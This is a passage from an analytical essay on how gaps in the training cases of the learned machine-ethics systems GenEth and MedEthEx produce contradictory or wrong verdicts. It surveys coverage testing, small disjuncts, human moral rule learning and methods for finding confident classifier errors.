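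Leaving out the cancer patient produces fewer errors but more serious ones. Of the three remaining patients, only the religious one faces harm, and the right decision in his case is to respect his autonomy. The program therefore has no example in which preventing harm justifies trying again. Patient 2's clause becomes Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, which has no bound on harm. Under this rule, if a patient panics and refuses a treatment that would prevent a stroke but improve his daily life only a little, the worker should accept his refusal.

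Whether two of these four count as errors depends on how much one trusts the standard, because they occur in the two situations that the experts' judgments did not settle. The other two contradict what follows from the cancer patient's case.

The contradictions that appear without the virus patient have a different cause. The clause for the cancer patient must exclude accepting his refusal (−2, −2, 2) and accepting the refusal of the patient with the growth (0, −4, 2). The program could exclude both by raising the bound on harm from −4 to 1 or the bound on doing good from −4 to −1. The second change is smaller. But if a treatment would bring no improvement, accepting the refusal and trying again tie on doing good, so both meet a bound of −1. When such a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, the rule makes each action preferable to the other. Choosing the bound on harm wouldn't have avoided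 this, because the patient with the growth would then have needed his own clause, and the smallest change would again have produced Δgood ≥ −1.

Leaving out the patient with the growth changes only the verdict on him. In all four runs, the principle is complete and consistent with the remaining cases.

### The driver who swerves around a pedestrian

GenEth's driving principle already has such a hole, without anyone removing a case. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver leaves his lane to avoid her. If the car took control, it would steer back into the lane and hit her. With harm scored as in Case 6, where a driver is about to run someone over, taking control has these differentials:

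(0, 2, −2, 0, −2)

The clause Δlane ≥ 1 makes taking control preferable. Leaving the driver in control has the opposite differentials, (0, −2, 2, 0, 2), and the clause Δharm avoided ≥ 1 makes leaving the driver in control preferable too.

Case 1 didn't prevent this, even though that driver also leaves his lane to go around something. Anderson and Anderson scored both actions −1 on lane-keeping in that case, presumably because the car would have swerved as well, so the difference is 0. The only training case where the actions differ on lane-keeping is Case 2, in which the driver is drifting and nobody is in danger, so no judgment required weighing lane-keeping against harm.

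The contradiction might go unnoticed when the system is running. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to sort actions into ranked groups, with equal preference inside each group. If a program interprets verdicts that prefer each action to the other as equal preference, it would treat hitting the pedestrian as no worse than leaving the driver alone, and its tie-breaking method would choose between them.

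One more judgment would fix this particular conflict. If the ethicist entered the pedestrian case with "leave him in control" as the answer, the search would have to exclude (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) from the lane clause. The clause would become Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm avoided ≥ −1, with the same exception that the case of the driver on his way to hospital added to the speeding clause.

Similar conflicts would remain elsewhere. Five duties make ten pairs, and the six training cases include no conflict between the duties in five of them: lane-keeping against collisions, speed or harm, and collisions against speed or harm. When the duties in one of these five pairs conflict by two points and nothing else is at stake, the principle makes each action preferable to the other.

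The learned rule does the same when preventing a collision conflicts with respecting the driver's autonomy, as when a driver is about to scrape a parked car at walking pace. This is more surprising, because Case 4, in which a driver brakes for a bale of hay, also involved this conflict. But Case 4 also involved four points of harm to people, and the bound on harm was enough to rule out leaving the driver in control, so the clause that favours leaving drivers alone never acquired a bound on collisions.

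The scales allow 18,225 combinations of the five differentials. The principle gives a verdict for every combination, but for 12,995 of them, or 71%, it makes each action preferable to the other. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, so 71% is not an estimate of how often a real car would face a contradiction. MedEthEx's published principle produces the same contradiction for 151 of 729 combinations, or 21%. None of the 151 belongs to the eighteen situations the system was built for, but some could arise in other dilemmas with the same three duties, and Anderson and colleagues planned to test the principle in such dilemmas.

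### Combinations, degrees and features

The pedestrian case is a missing combination of features. The encoding includes both lane-keeping and harm, and both appear in the training cases, but they never conflict there. MedEthEx has a similar gap without the cancer patient, because no other case involves a patient with impaired autonomy who stands to suffer harm. The learned rule then gives a single wrong answer instead of a contradiction, because only one action satisfies a clause. Whether a gap leads to a wrong answer or a contradiction depends on the bounds that the other training cases produce.

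A degree can also be absent. The driving cases contain only two-point differences in autonomy. Suppose the car could also sound a warning, and an ethicist scored that halfway between taking control and leaving the driver alone. For the driver in Case 1, the principle gives these verdicts:

- Warning him and leaving him alone are each preferable to the other.
- Taking control and warning him are each preferable to the other.
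- Leaving him alone is preferable to taking control, and the reverse is false.

If two actions count as equal when the rule prefers each to the other, then leaving him alone is equal to warning him, and warning him is equal to taking control. But leaving him alone is better than taking control, so the three actions cannot be ranked. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, but lower bounds don't guarantee transitivity, and no training case has the one-point difference that would have exposed the problem.

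The third kind of gap is a missing feature. MedEthEx's scores for avoiding harm count only harm to the patient. If the religious patient's infection were highly contagious, his case would still be scored (−4, −4, 3), and the principle would still yield a single clear answer, that the worker should accept his refusal. Many people would want to know the risk to his neighbours before accepting it.

### Starting general or starting specific

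These symptoms also depend on the direction of the search. The Andersons' learners start with the most general clause. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the risk, describing the space that MedEthEx's second clause covers as "somewhat speculative", and they treat cases inside it as positive until evidence shows otherwise. In the *GenEth* paper, Anderson and Anderson criticize a rule extracted from a decision tree, another kind of learned model, partly because it covered fewer cases outside the training set than their own principle did. But broader coverage only helps if the additional verdicts are right.

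A specific-first learner works in the opposite direction. In its most cautious form, it sets each clause's lower bounds at the differentials of a positive case. From the virus patient's case, it learns the clause Δharm avoided ≥ 0, Δgood ≥ −2 and Δautonomy ≥ 2. The clause covers another pair of actions only if the first action's differential on every duty is at least as high as it was for accepting his refusal.

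Repeating the deletions with this learner gives no wrong verdicts and no contradictions, but it leaves some situations without a verdict. Many logic programs fill such gaps with a default by making a closed-world assumption, which treats any statement they can't prove as false. A worker might then be told to accept a refusal unless the principle proves that trying again is preferable. The last two columns show how many verdicts are wrong with each possible default.

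| Patient left out | No verdict | Wrong if the default is "accept" | Wrong if the default is "try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1. Religious refusal | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 2. False rumour | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Denial of cancer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4. Facial growth | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The situations without a verdict include every one that the general-first learner got wrong or contradicted in the same run. The specific-first learner therefore reveals the gap by giving no verdict, but the default hides it by supplying one. If the default is to try again, leaving out the cancer patient or the patient with the growth causes no errors. A designer who tested only the finished program could reasonably conclude that those cases were redundant, and would discover the mistake only by changing the default.

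A default can still be a sensible precaution, as in the imaginary care robot's rule about taking insulin. In MedEthEx's dilemma, neither default is obviously safer, because one risks preventable harm and the other risks badgering people who have made up their minds.

With few cases, the specific-first learner also leaves too many choices undecided to be much use. Trained on the six driving cases, it gives no verdict on the driver who swerves around the pedestrian, which is far better than treating the two actions as equal. But it also gives no verdict between warning the driver in Case 1 and leaving him alone, although the only difference is that one action respects his autonomy more.

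| What is absent | General-first learner | Specific-first learner |
|---|---|---|
| A combination | A wrong verdict, or verdicts in both directions | No verdict |
| A degree | Often verdicts in both directions | No verdict between the degrees in the training cases |
| A feature | A wrong verdict with nothing to reveal it | The same |

Even the cautious, specific-first learner accepts the contagious patient's refusal, as MedEthEx does, because his differentials exactly match those of a training case.

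### Why rare exceptions suffer most

In 1989, the computer scientists Robert Holte, Liane Acker and Bruce Porter described what they called the problem of small disjuncts. A disjunct is one of the alternatives in an "or" rule, so each clause of a principle is a disjunct. A small disjunct correctly classifies only a few training examples. The researchers found that many small disjuncts have high error rates, and that removing the bad ones without damaging the rest of the rule is difficult. They also tried dropping the usual preference for the most general clause, with partial success.

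A rough calculation shows that a clause is less reliable when it covers few training cases. Suppose a clause has covered n randomly chosen cases without a mistake, and that every error rate was equally likely beforehand. The chance that it will be wrong about the next case it covers is 1/(n + 2), which is about 1% after a hundred cases, 8% after ten and 33% after one. These estimates are optimistic for a learned clause, because the search shaped the clause to fit those cases.

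Every clause in MedEthEx covers a single positive training case. So do four of the five driving clauses, while the fifth, on harm, covers three. Small clauses therefore make up nearly all of both rules, rather than a few exceptions to larger, well-supported ones. But the calculation assumes random cases, and MedEthEx's designers chose very informative ones, so it would be unfair to expect a third of its verdicts to be wrong.

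In a larger collection, more cases would support the ordinary clauses, but few would support the exceptions. If a kind of exception occurs in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. One example can show that an exception exists without showing where it ends. The speeding clause, for instance, requires Δharm avoided ≥ −1 because the hospital case had a difference of −2 and the search stopped one point above it. No one had judged that a one-point harm should be tolerated to stop someone speeding.

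Allowing for mistaken judgments makes this worse. A program given only numbers and labels can't distinguish a clause that covers one genuine exception from one that covers a wrong label. A learner that drops poorly supported clauses will therefore drop some true exceptions too. In ethics, these may include emergencies, which are rare partly because people try to prevent them, and which tend to have high stakes.

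Experts can improve on random sampling here by deliberately including the emergency. One hand-picked case with a pedestrian would improve the driving principle more than hundreds of ordinary cases with drifting drivers. But when someone picks the cases by hand, it is harder to know what to infer from the missing ones.

### What people infer from the cases they are shown

People also have to extend moral rules beyond the examples they have seen, and in experiments they often do so more narrowly than GenEth would. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains this with the size principle, which researchers had already used to explain how people learn words. If several nested hypotheses fit the examples, the smallest is the most probable, because the larger ones would probably have produced examples outside the smallest.

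May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates the idea with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting a 6 or higher. Any of the dice could produce this result, but each number from 1 to 5 has a 1/6 chance on a six-sided die and a 1/10 chance on a ten-sided one. Over twelve rolls, the result therefore favours the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1.

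Suppose a child learns a moral rule from examples of people breaking it. The rule could be narrow and forbid only causing some outcome, or wide and also forbid allowing it. If half of all violations of the wide rule involve allowing the outcome, then n examples that all involve causing it favour the narrow rule by 2ⁿ to 1. After five examples, that is 32 to 1. The child can learn that allowing the outcome is permitted without anyone telling her so.

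*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, describes adults who saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. If every sample was an action that caused the outcome, participants extended the rule to similar actions but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. To teach them the wider rule, the experimenters had to include failures to act among the samples.

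Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single sample was enough to produce the narrow interpretation. The size principle alone can't easily explain this, since one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 in the calculation above. People seem to start out expecting rules to be about actions. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it because most of the rules they learn are about actions. Their three studies support this to some extent, because participants formed expectations about rules in general from the violations they had seen.

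Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested a different boundary, the group of people a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. The adults and the children aged 7 and 8 used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule applied only to that group. The younger children mostly judged that it applied to everyone, whatever the evidence. Adults and children inferred inclusive rules more often than a Bayesian model with no initial bias would, so people don't always prefer the smallest hypothesis that fits.

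This reasoning depends on how the examples were chosen. The absence of one kind of violation is evidence against the wide rule only if the examples would probably have included that kind had the wide rule been correct. An ethicist who picks cases on which her colleagues agree may leave out failures to act because they are controversial or because she didn't think of them. If she would have left them out under either rule, their absence favours neither. GenEth makes no inference from how the cases were chosen. It takes the most general clause that fits them, so someone who reads the six driving cases may infer a much narrower rule than the program does.

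A learner can infer more from a missing case when the teacher is trying to be exhaustive. People tend to assume that an action is permitted if no rule forbids it, and May reports Nichols's suggestion that they could learn this assumption from how teachers choose examples. If parents mention all the important prohibitions, a child can take silence as permission. A closed-world default similarly assumes that an exception missing from the training cases doesn't exist, which is justified only if someone tried to include every important exception.

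A rule meant to cover failures to act therefore needs at least one failure to act among its examples. In the Andersons' encoding, though, adding such a case would not show whether the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters, because both are scored the same way. A car that steers into a pedestrian and a car that fails to brake for one can receive the same score on harm. If an ethicist thinks the first is worse, the learner has no feature to represent the difference.

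*Learning social rules* objects more broadly that learning narrowly from examples makes sense for arbitrary rules, but moral rules have purposes, and someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to new cases or spot a loophole. May similarly argues that statistical learning leaves out an important way people revise their morality. He suggests that many Americans became more accepting of gay people without needing new examples of violations, because they loved a daughter or friend who came out and noticed that this love didn't fit with their other attitudes.

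The lane clause illustrates what purposes could add. Drivers keep to their lanes largely to avoid hitting anyone. A person who knew this would not need a training case to see that lane-keeping can't justify steering into a pedestrian. GenEth stores lane-keeping and harm as two separate numbers, with no record that lane-keeping matters because it helps prevent harm.

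## How can gaps in a case set be measured and found?

The driving principle contradicts itself over the pedestrian because lane-keeping never conflicts with preventing harm in the training cases. Counting how often each pair of duties conflicts makes such gaps easy to see. Anderson and Anderson don't publish such a count, so the table below is based on a hand count of their cases. Its last column shows which duty wins under their final principle when the two conflict by two points and nothing else is at stake. "Contradiction" means that the principle makes each action preferable to the other.

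| Conflicting duties | Training cases with this conflict | Which duty wins |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping and autonomy | 2 | Lane-keeping |
| Speed limit and autonomy | 3, 5 | Speed limit |
| Preventing harm and autonomy | 4, 6 | Preventing harm |
| Preventing harm and speed limit | 3 | Preventing harm |
| Avoiding collisions and autonomy | 4 | Contradiction |
| Avoiding collisions and lane-keeping | None | Contradiction |
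| Avoiding collisions and speed limit | None | Contradiction |
| Avoiding collisions and preventing harm | None | Contradiction |
| Lane-keeping and speed limit | None | Contradiction |
| Lane-keeping and preventing harm | None | Contradiction |

The cases test five of the ten pairs of duties, but that count overstates the coverage because the only conflict over collisions, in Case 4, also involves harm. Only three pairs conflict in a case where no other duty is at stake, and all three include autonomy.

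### Counting combinations

Software testers use a more general version of this count, called combinatorial coverage. Interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures, so testers can find most faults without trying every possible combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the measure to data. For a chosen number of features t, it is

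t-way coverage = combinations of t feature values that appear in the data ÷ combinations of t feature values that are possible

Two-way coverage can be calculated for the driving cases if each duty differential is recorded only as negative, zero or positive. Each pair of duties then has nine possible combinations, so the ten pairs have 90. The six cases and their reversals contain 50 of these, or 56%.

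The 40 missing combinations are not equally important:

- Twelve are missing because the two actions never tie on autonomy. A car that already has control and must choose between braking and steering would face such a tie.
- Sixteen have both duties on the same side, where the right answer is usually easy.
- Ten are the five missing conflicts, each in both directions.
- Two have a difference in collisions but none in harm, as when a driver is about to scrape a parked car.

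A covering array is a set of cases that contains every combination of t values at least once. Five cases would come close for the driving duties, if a plus sign means that the first action is better on a duty and a minus sign that it is worse:

| Case | Collisions | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | + | + | + | − |
| B | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| C | + | − | 0 | + | + |
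| D | + | + | − | 0 | + |
| E | + | + | + | − | 0 |

With their reversals, these five cases cover 80 of the 90 combinations and include all ten conflicts. The other ten combinations are ties on both duties. GenEth's six cases cover far fewer combinations.

But the ethicist's answers could be hard to interpret, because every case sets one duty against three others. If she chooses the action that prevents harm in Case A, she shows that preventing harm can outweigh lane-keeping, autonomy and the speed limit together. In Case C, she would presumably reject the action that is better only for lane-keeping, but that wouldn't show whether collisions, speed or harm alone would have been enough to outweigh it. Ten cases with one conflict each would take twice as many judgments, but each answer would be clear.

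Finer scales require more cases for full coverage. If two differentials can each take integer values from −4 to 4, the pair has 81 combinations. A case and its reversal supply at most two of them, so an ethicist would have to judge at least 40 cases. Extra duties add less work, because each case covers one combination for every pair of duties. Going from five duties to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, while the number of complete sign combinations rises from 243 to 59,049.

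### Does better coverage mean fewer errors?

Cody and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls on a map of image types that a second network produced. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier correctly identified about 49% of the images whose pairs of feature values had all appeared in training, but only about 18% of those with at least one new pair.

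This result depended on the fourth feature, the only one that changed much when an image rotated. In early experiments without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. A high coverage score can therefore be meaningless if the feature list omits whatever makes the new cases different.

Averages can also hide gaps. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, examined records of 6,889 people from a data set about software that predicts reoffending. They found 65 combinations of sex, age, race and marital status with fewer than ten people. To keep the list short, they left out any combination that was part of a broader one with fewer than ten. The records included only two widowed Hispanic people, for example, and both had reoffended several times.

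Asudeh and colleagues then removed all Hispanic women's records from the training data. The resulting classifier correctly classified fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in a test set, although its overall accuracy was still 76%. Its accuracy on this group rose as the researchers restored records of other Hispanic women, and the improvement slowed at about 40 records. With only 20 people in the test group, each person changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, but the overall accuracy clearly did not reveal the poor performance on this group.

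The same shortcut would help an ethicist with the driving cases, because a list of the most general gaps would begin with "no tie on autonomy" and leave out the twelve missing pairs that follow from it. Asudeh and colleagues also use a program to suggest a small set of records that would close the gaps, after an expert rules out unrealistic combinations. In the reoffending data, five kinds of person were enough to fill every realistic two-way gap.

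Filling every gap still doesn't find every error. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures by changing the picture, for example by blurring it, and the question, for example by adding typing errors. For two of the models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one of 400 combinations of changes. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test.

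| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found in the two models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Covering every pair of settings | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

Testing based on where earlier systems had failed worked better than covering pairs, which worked better than testing at random. An ethicist working on a new principle could start with the kinds of conflict that caused contradictions in an old one. A team building a care robot might first test whether any clause makes one duty sufficient regardless of harm, because that fault caused the driving principle's problem in the pedestrian case.

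A single example in each cell is also weak evidence. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that, for aircraft data, checking that every range of values contains an example doesn't show that each range contains enough. In an ethical case set, one judgment per cell can't show whether another ethicist would have judged the case differently.

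### Checks that need no new judgments

Coverage depends only on the cases. A program can find other problems by applying the finished principle to every possible situation, without asking anyone what is right.

For the driving duties, let each differential be −2, 0 or 2. That gives 243 combinations. Leaving out the complete tie and counting each situation and its reversal once leaves 121 situations. Applying the published principle to all of them gives these results:

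| Result | Situations |
|---|---|
| Each action is preferable to the other | 65 |
| Neither action is preferable | 0 |
| One action is preferable, but only under clauses that each cover a single training case | 20 |
| One action is preferable under the clause on harm, which covers three training cases | 36 |

One of the 65 contradictions can be resolved without an ethicist. When two actions differ only in that one avoids a collision, the principle makes each preferable to the other. An action that is better in one respect and no worse in any other should be preferred. A program could generate all such pairs and add the wrong verdicts as negative cases before anyone judges a dilemma.

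The other 64 contradictions are candidate questions for a person. It makes sense to start with the six simplest, which are the pairs marked as contradictions in the first table. Of the 20 situations that depend on thinly supported clauses, two are Cases 1 and 2, which leaves 18 more questions. At two minutes each, an ethicist could answer all 82 in less than three hours. Writing believable stories and discarding impossible ones would probably take longer than judging them.

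Another check is to train a second learner on the same cases and compare the two learners' verdicts. The cautious learner that sets its bounds at the training cases gives no verdict in 77 of the 121 situations, including all 65 contradictions. In the other 12 of those 77, GenEth's principle gives a single verdict. One of the 12 is the driver who is only mildly over the speed limit. The cautious learner has no verdict for this driver because the only driver in training who had control taken away for speeding was going much faster.

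A principle that passes these checks gives one answer in every situation on the list, but the answer can be wrong. After four cases, GenEth's principle gave one verdict on the driver about to hit a pedestrian, which was wrong, under a clause that covered two training cases. Counting pairs would also have missed the gap, because harm and autonomy already conflict in Case 4. Checking three-way coverage would have caught it, because every case that set harm against autonomy also involved a difference in collisions.

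### Finding confident mistakes

An error that a system makes with high confidence is often called an unknown unknown. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The program can separate them by colour alone, so it may confidently classify a white dog as a cat.

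Active queries are unlikely to find this error, because a learner that queries its least certain cases will choose an animal of an unclear colour. Keeping several models helps only if their predictions differ, and they may all have learned to use colour. GenEth's four driving cases are a more hopeful example, because a rule based on harm fits them as well as the rule the program chose. The two rules give different answers about the pedestrian, and a learner that kept both would detect the disagreement. Keeping more rules doesn't help, though, when a feature is missing.

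One way to find gaps is to pay people to look for mistakes. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in *Beat the Machine* with two programs that help advertisers avoid offensive web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Checking random pages would be a slow way to test the hate speech program. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the program misses 5% of those, a person has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

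The researchers redesigned the task several times. At first, workers on Mechanical Turk submitted pages and waited, sometimes for hours, to learn whether the program had misclassified them. Once the system showed its classification immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then created separate tasks for the two kinds of error. Finally, they tied the bonus to the program's confidence, so that workers earned the maximum of 50 cents only for pages it had misclassified with full confidence. Other people checked the workers' answers.

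For hate speech, the program misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages that the researchers sampled evenly across its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

These percentages overstate the savings. Workers could see the program's answer before they submitted a page, so they may have discarded many failed attempts that the 27% doesn't include. The errors were still valuable. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them, and it classified the others fairly well, so the original program had missed whole kinds of page rather than just isolated oddities.

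It is easier to find counterexamples to a learned principle than to a classifier, because people can read the principle. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) applies a similar idea to opaque models. It shows workers a readable rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and asks them for an example that contradicts it. GenEth's clauses need no approximation, so an ethicist who reads "Δlane ≥ 1" can look for a driver who should stay out of his lane, and may well think of the pedestrian within a minute.

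Lakkaraju and colleagues automated more of the search. Their method starts with a pool of cases that the model has classified confidently, and proceeds as follows:

1. Group cases with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description.
2. Ask a person for the correct label of one case from each group.
3. Choose the next group by weighing how many errors it has produced against how little the program knows about it.
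4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on three collections of text and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with a person checking up to 20% of the pool. For the pictures, they reproduced the colour problem by training only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The program repeatedly chose from groups of white and brown dogs and rarely chose white cats. On all four data sets, they report better results than from choosing cases at random, choosing the least certain cases or choosing those least like the training data. In these experiments, though, the person's answers were always correct.

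A hospital could search its records the same way by grouping past patients for whom the principle gave a clear verdict and asking ethicists about a few from each group. But a budget of 20% is large if an ethicist must read a patient's history for each label. Lakkaraju and colleagues also assume that errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. If nobody records whether a patient is contagious, contagious patients will be scattered among the groups. Finding one error then won't help to find the next, and the search will be no better than a blind one, as the researchers acknowledge.

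### Finding features that nobody recorded

People who invent their own cases can go beyond the recorded features. Someone trying to find a case that MedEthEx gets wrong might well think of the contagious patient, and the ethicist would then see that his scores leave something out.

Researchers who study how groups write rules also use concrete cases for this purpose. In PolicyCraft, a 2024 system, community members write cases by hand and discuss them as they work out a policy. *Botender* (2025) describes a tool for communities that share a chatbot. The tool generates cases meant to provoke discussion, so that members can find where they disagree about the bot's behaviour and improve its instructions. Members raise objections to cases the tool supplies, which is roughly the reverse of how GenEth's help function works.

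Disagreement is especially useful when two people judge the same scores differently. Suppose a nurse would press the patient to accept treatment and a doctor would not. If asked for reasons, the nurse may mention the other patients on the ward. A vote would have recorded only that they disagreed. But once people have heard each other's reasons, their judgments are no longer independent, so it is safer to collect everyone's first verdict and reasons privately, then discuss the cases on which they differ.

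Written policies for language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can list everything that users might ask. *PolicyPad* (2025) presents a tool for drafting such policies collaboratively. Other tools, such as AI Policy Projector, let a policy designer arrange examples of a model's behaviour into regions on a map and attach rules to those regions. A region full of examples with no rule is a visible gap. The map doesn't show kinds of requests that nobody has collected, so an empty area may be unimportant or merely unexplored.

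A language model can help match cases to a policy. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to analyse a request against a written policy and cite the relevant passages. Policy writers could collect the requests for which the model finds no relevant passage and review those first. This would catch missing rules more reliably than missing considerations, because a model can nearly always find some passage that seems to apply. For example, MedEthEx could easily cite a clause for the contagious patient.

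Reasons can also be used to estimate roughly how many features are still missing. Suppose several ethicists give 60 reasons for their verdicts, counting repeats, and six of those reasons come up only once. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance that the next reason will be new at 6/60, or 10%. If further interviews bring this down to 1%, more interviews with similar people probably won't add much. The estimate applies only to people like those interviewed. For ethicists who have never worked on a ward, it could easily fall to 1% without any of them mentioning infection, so the team should also ask nurses and patients.
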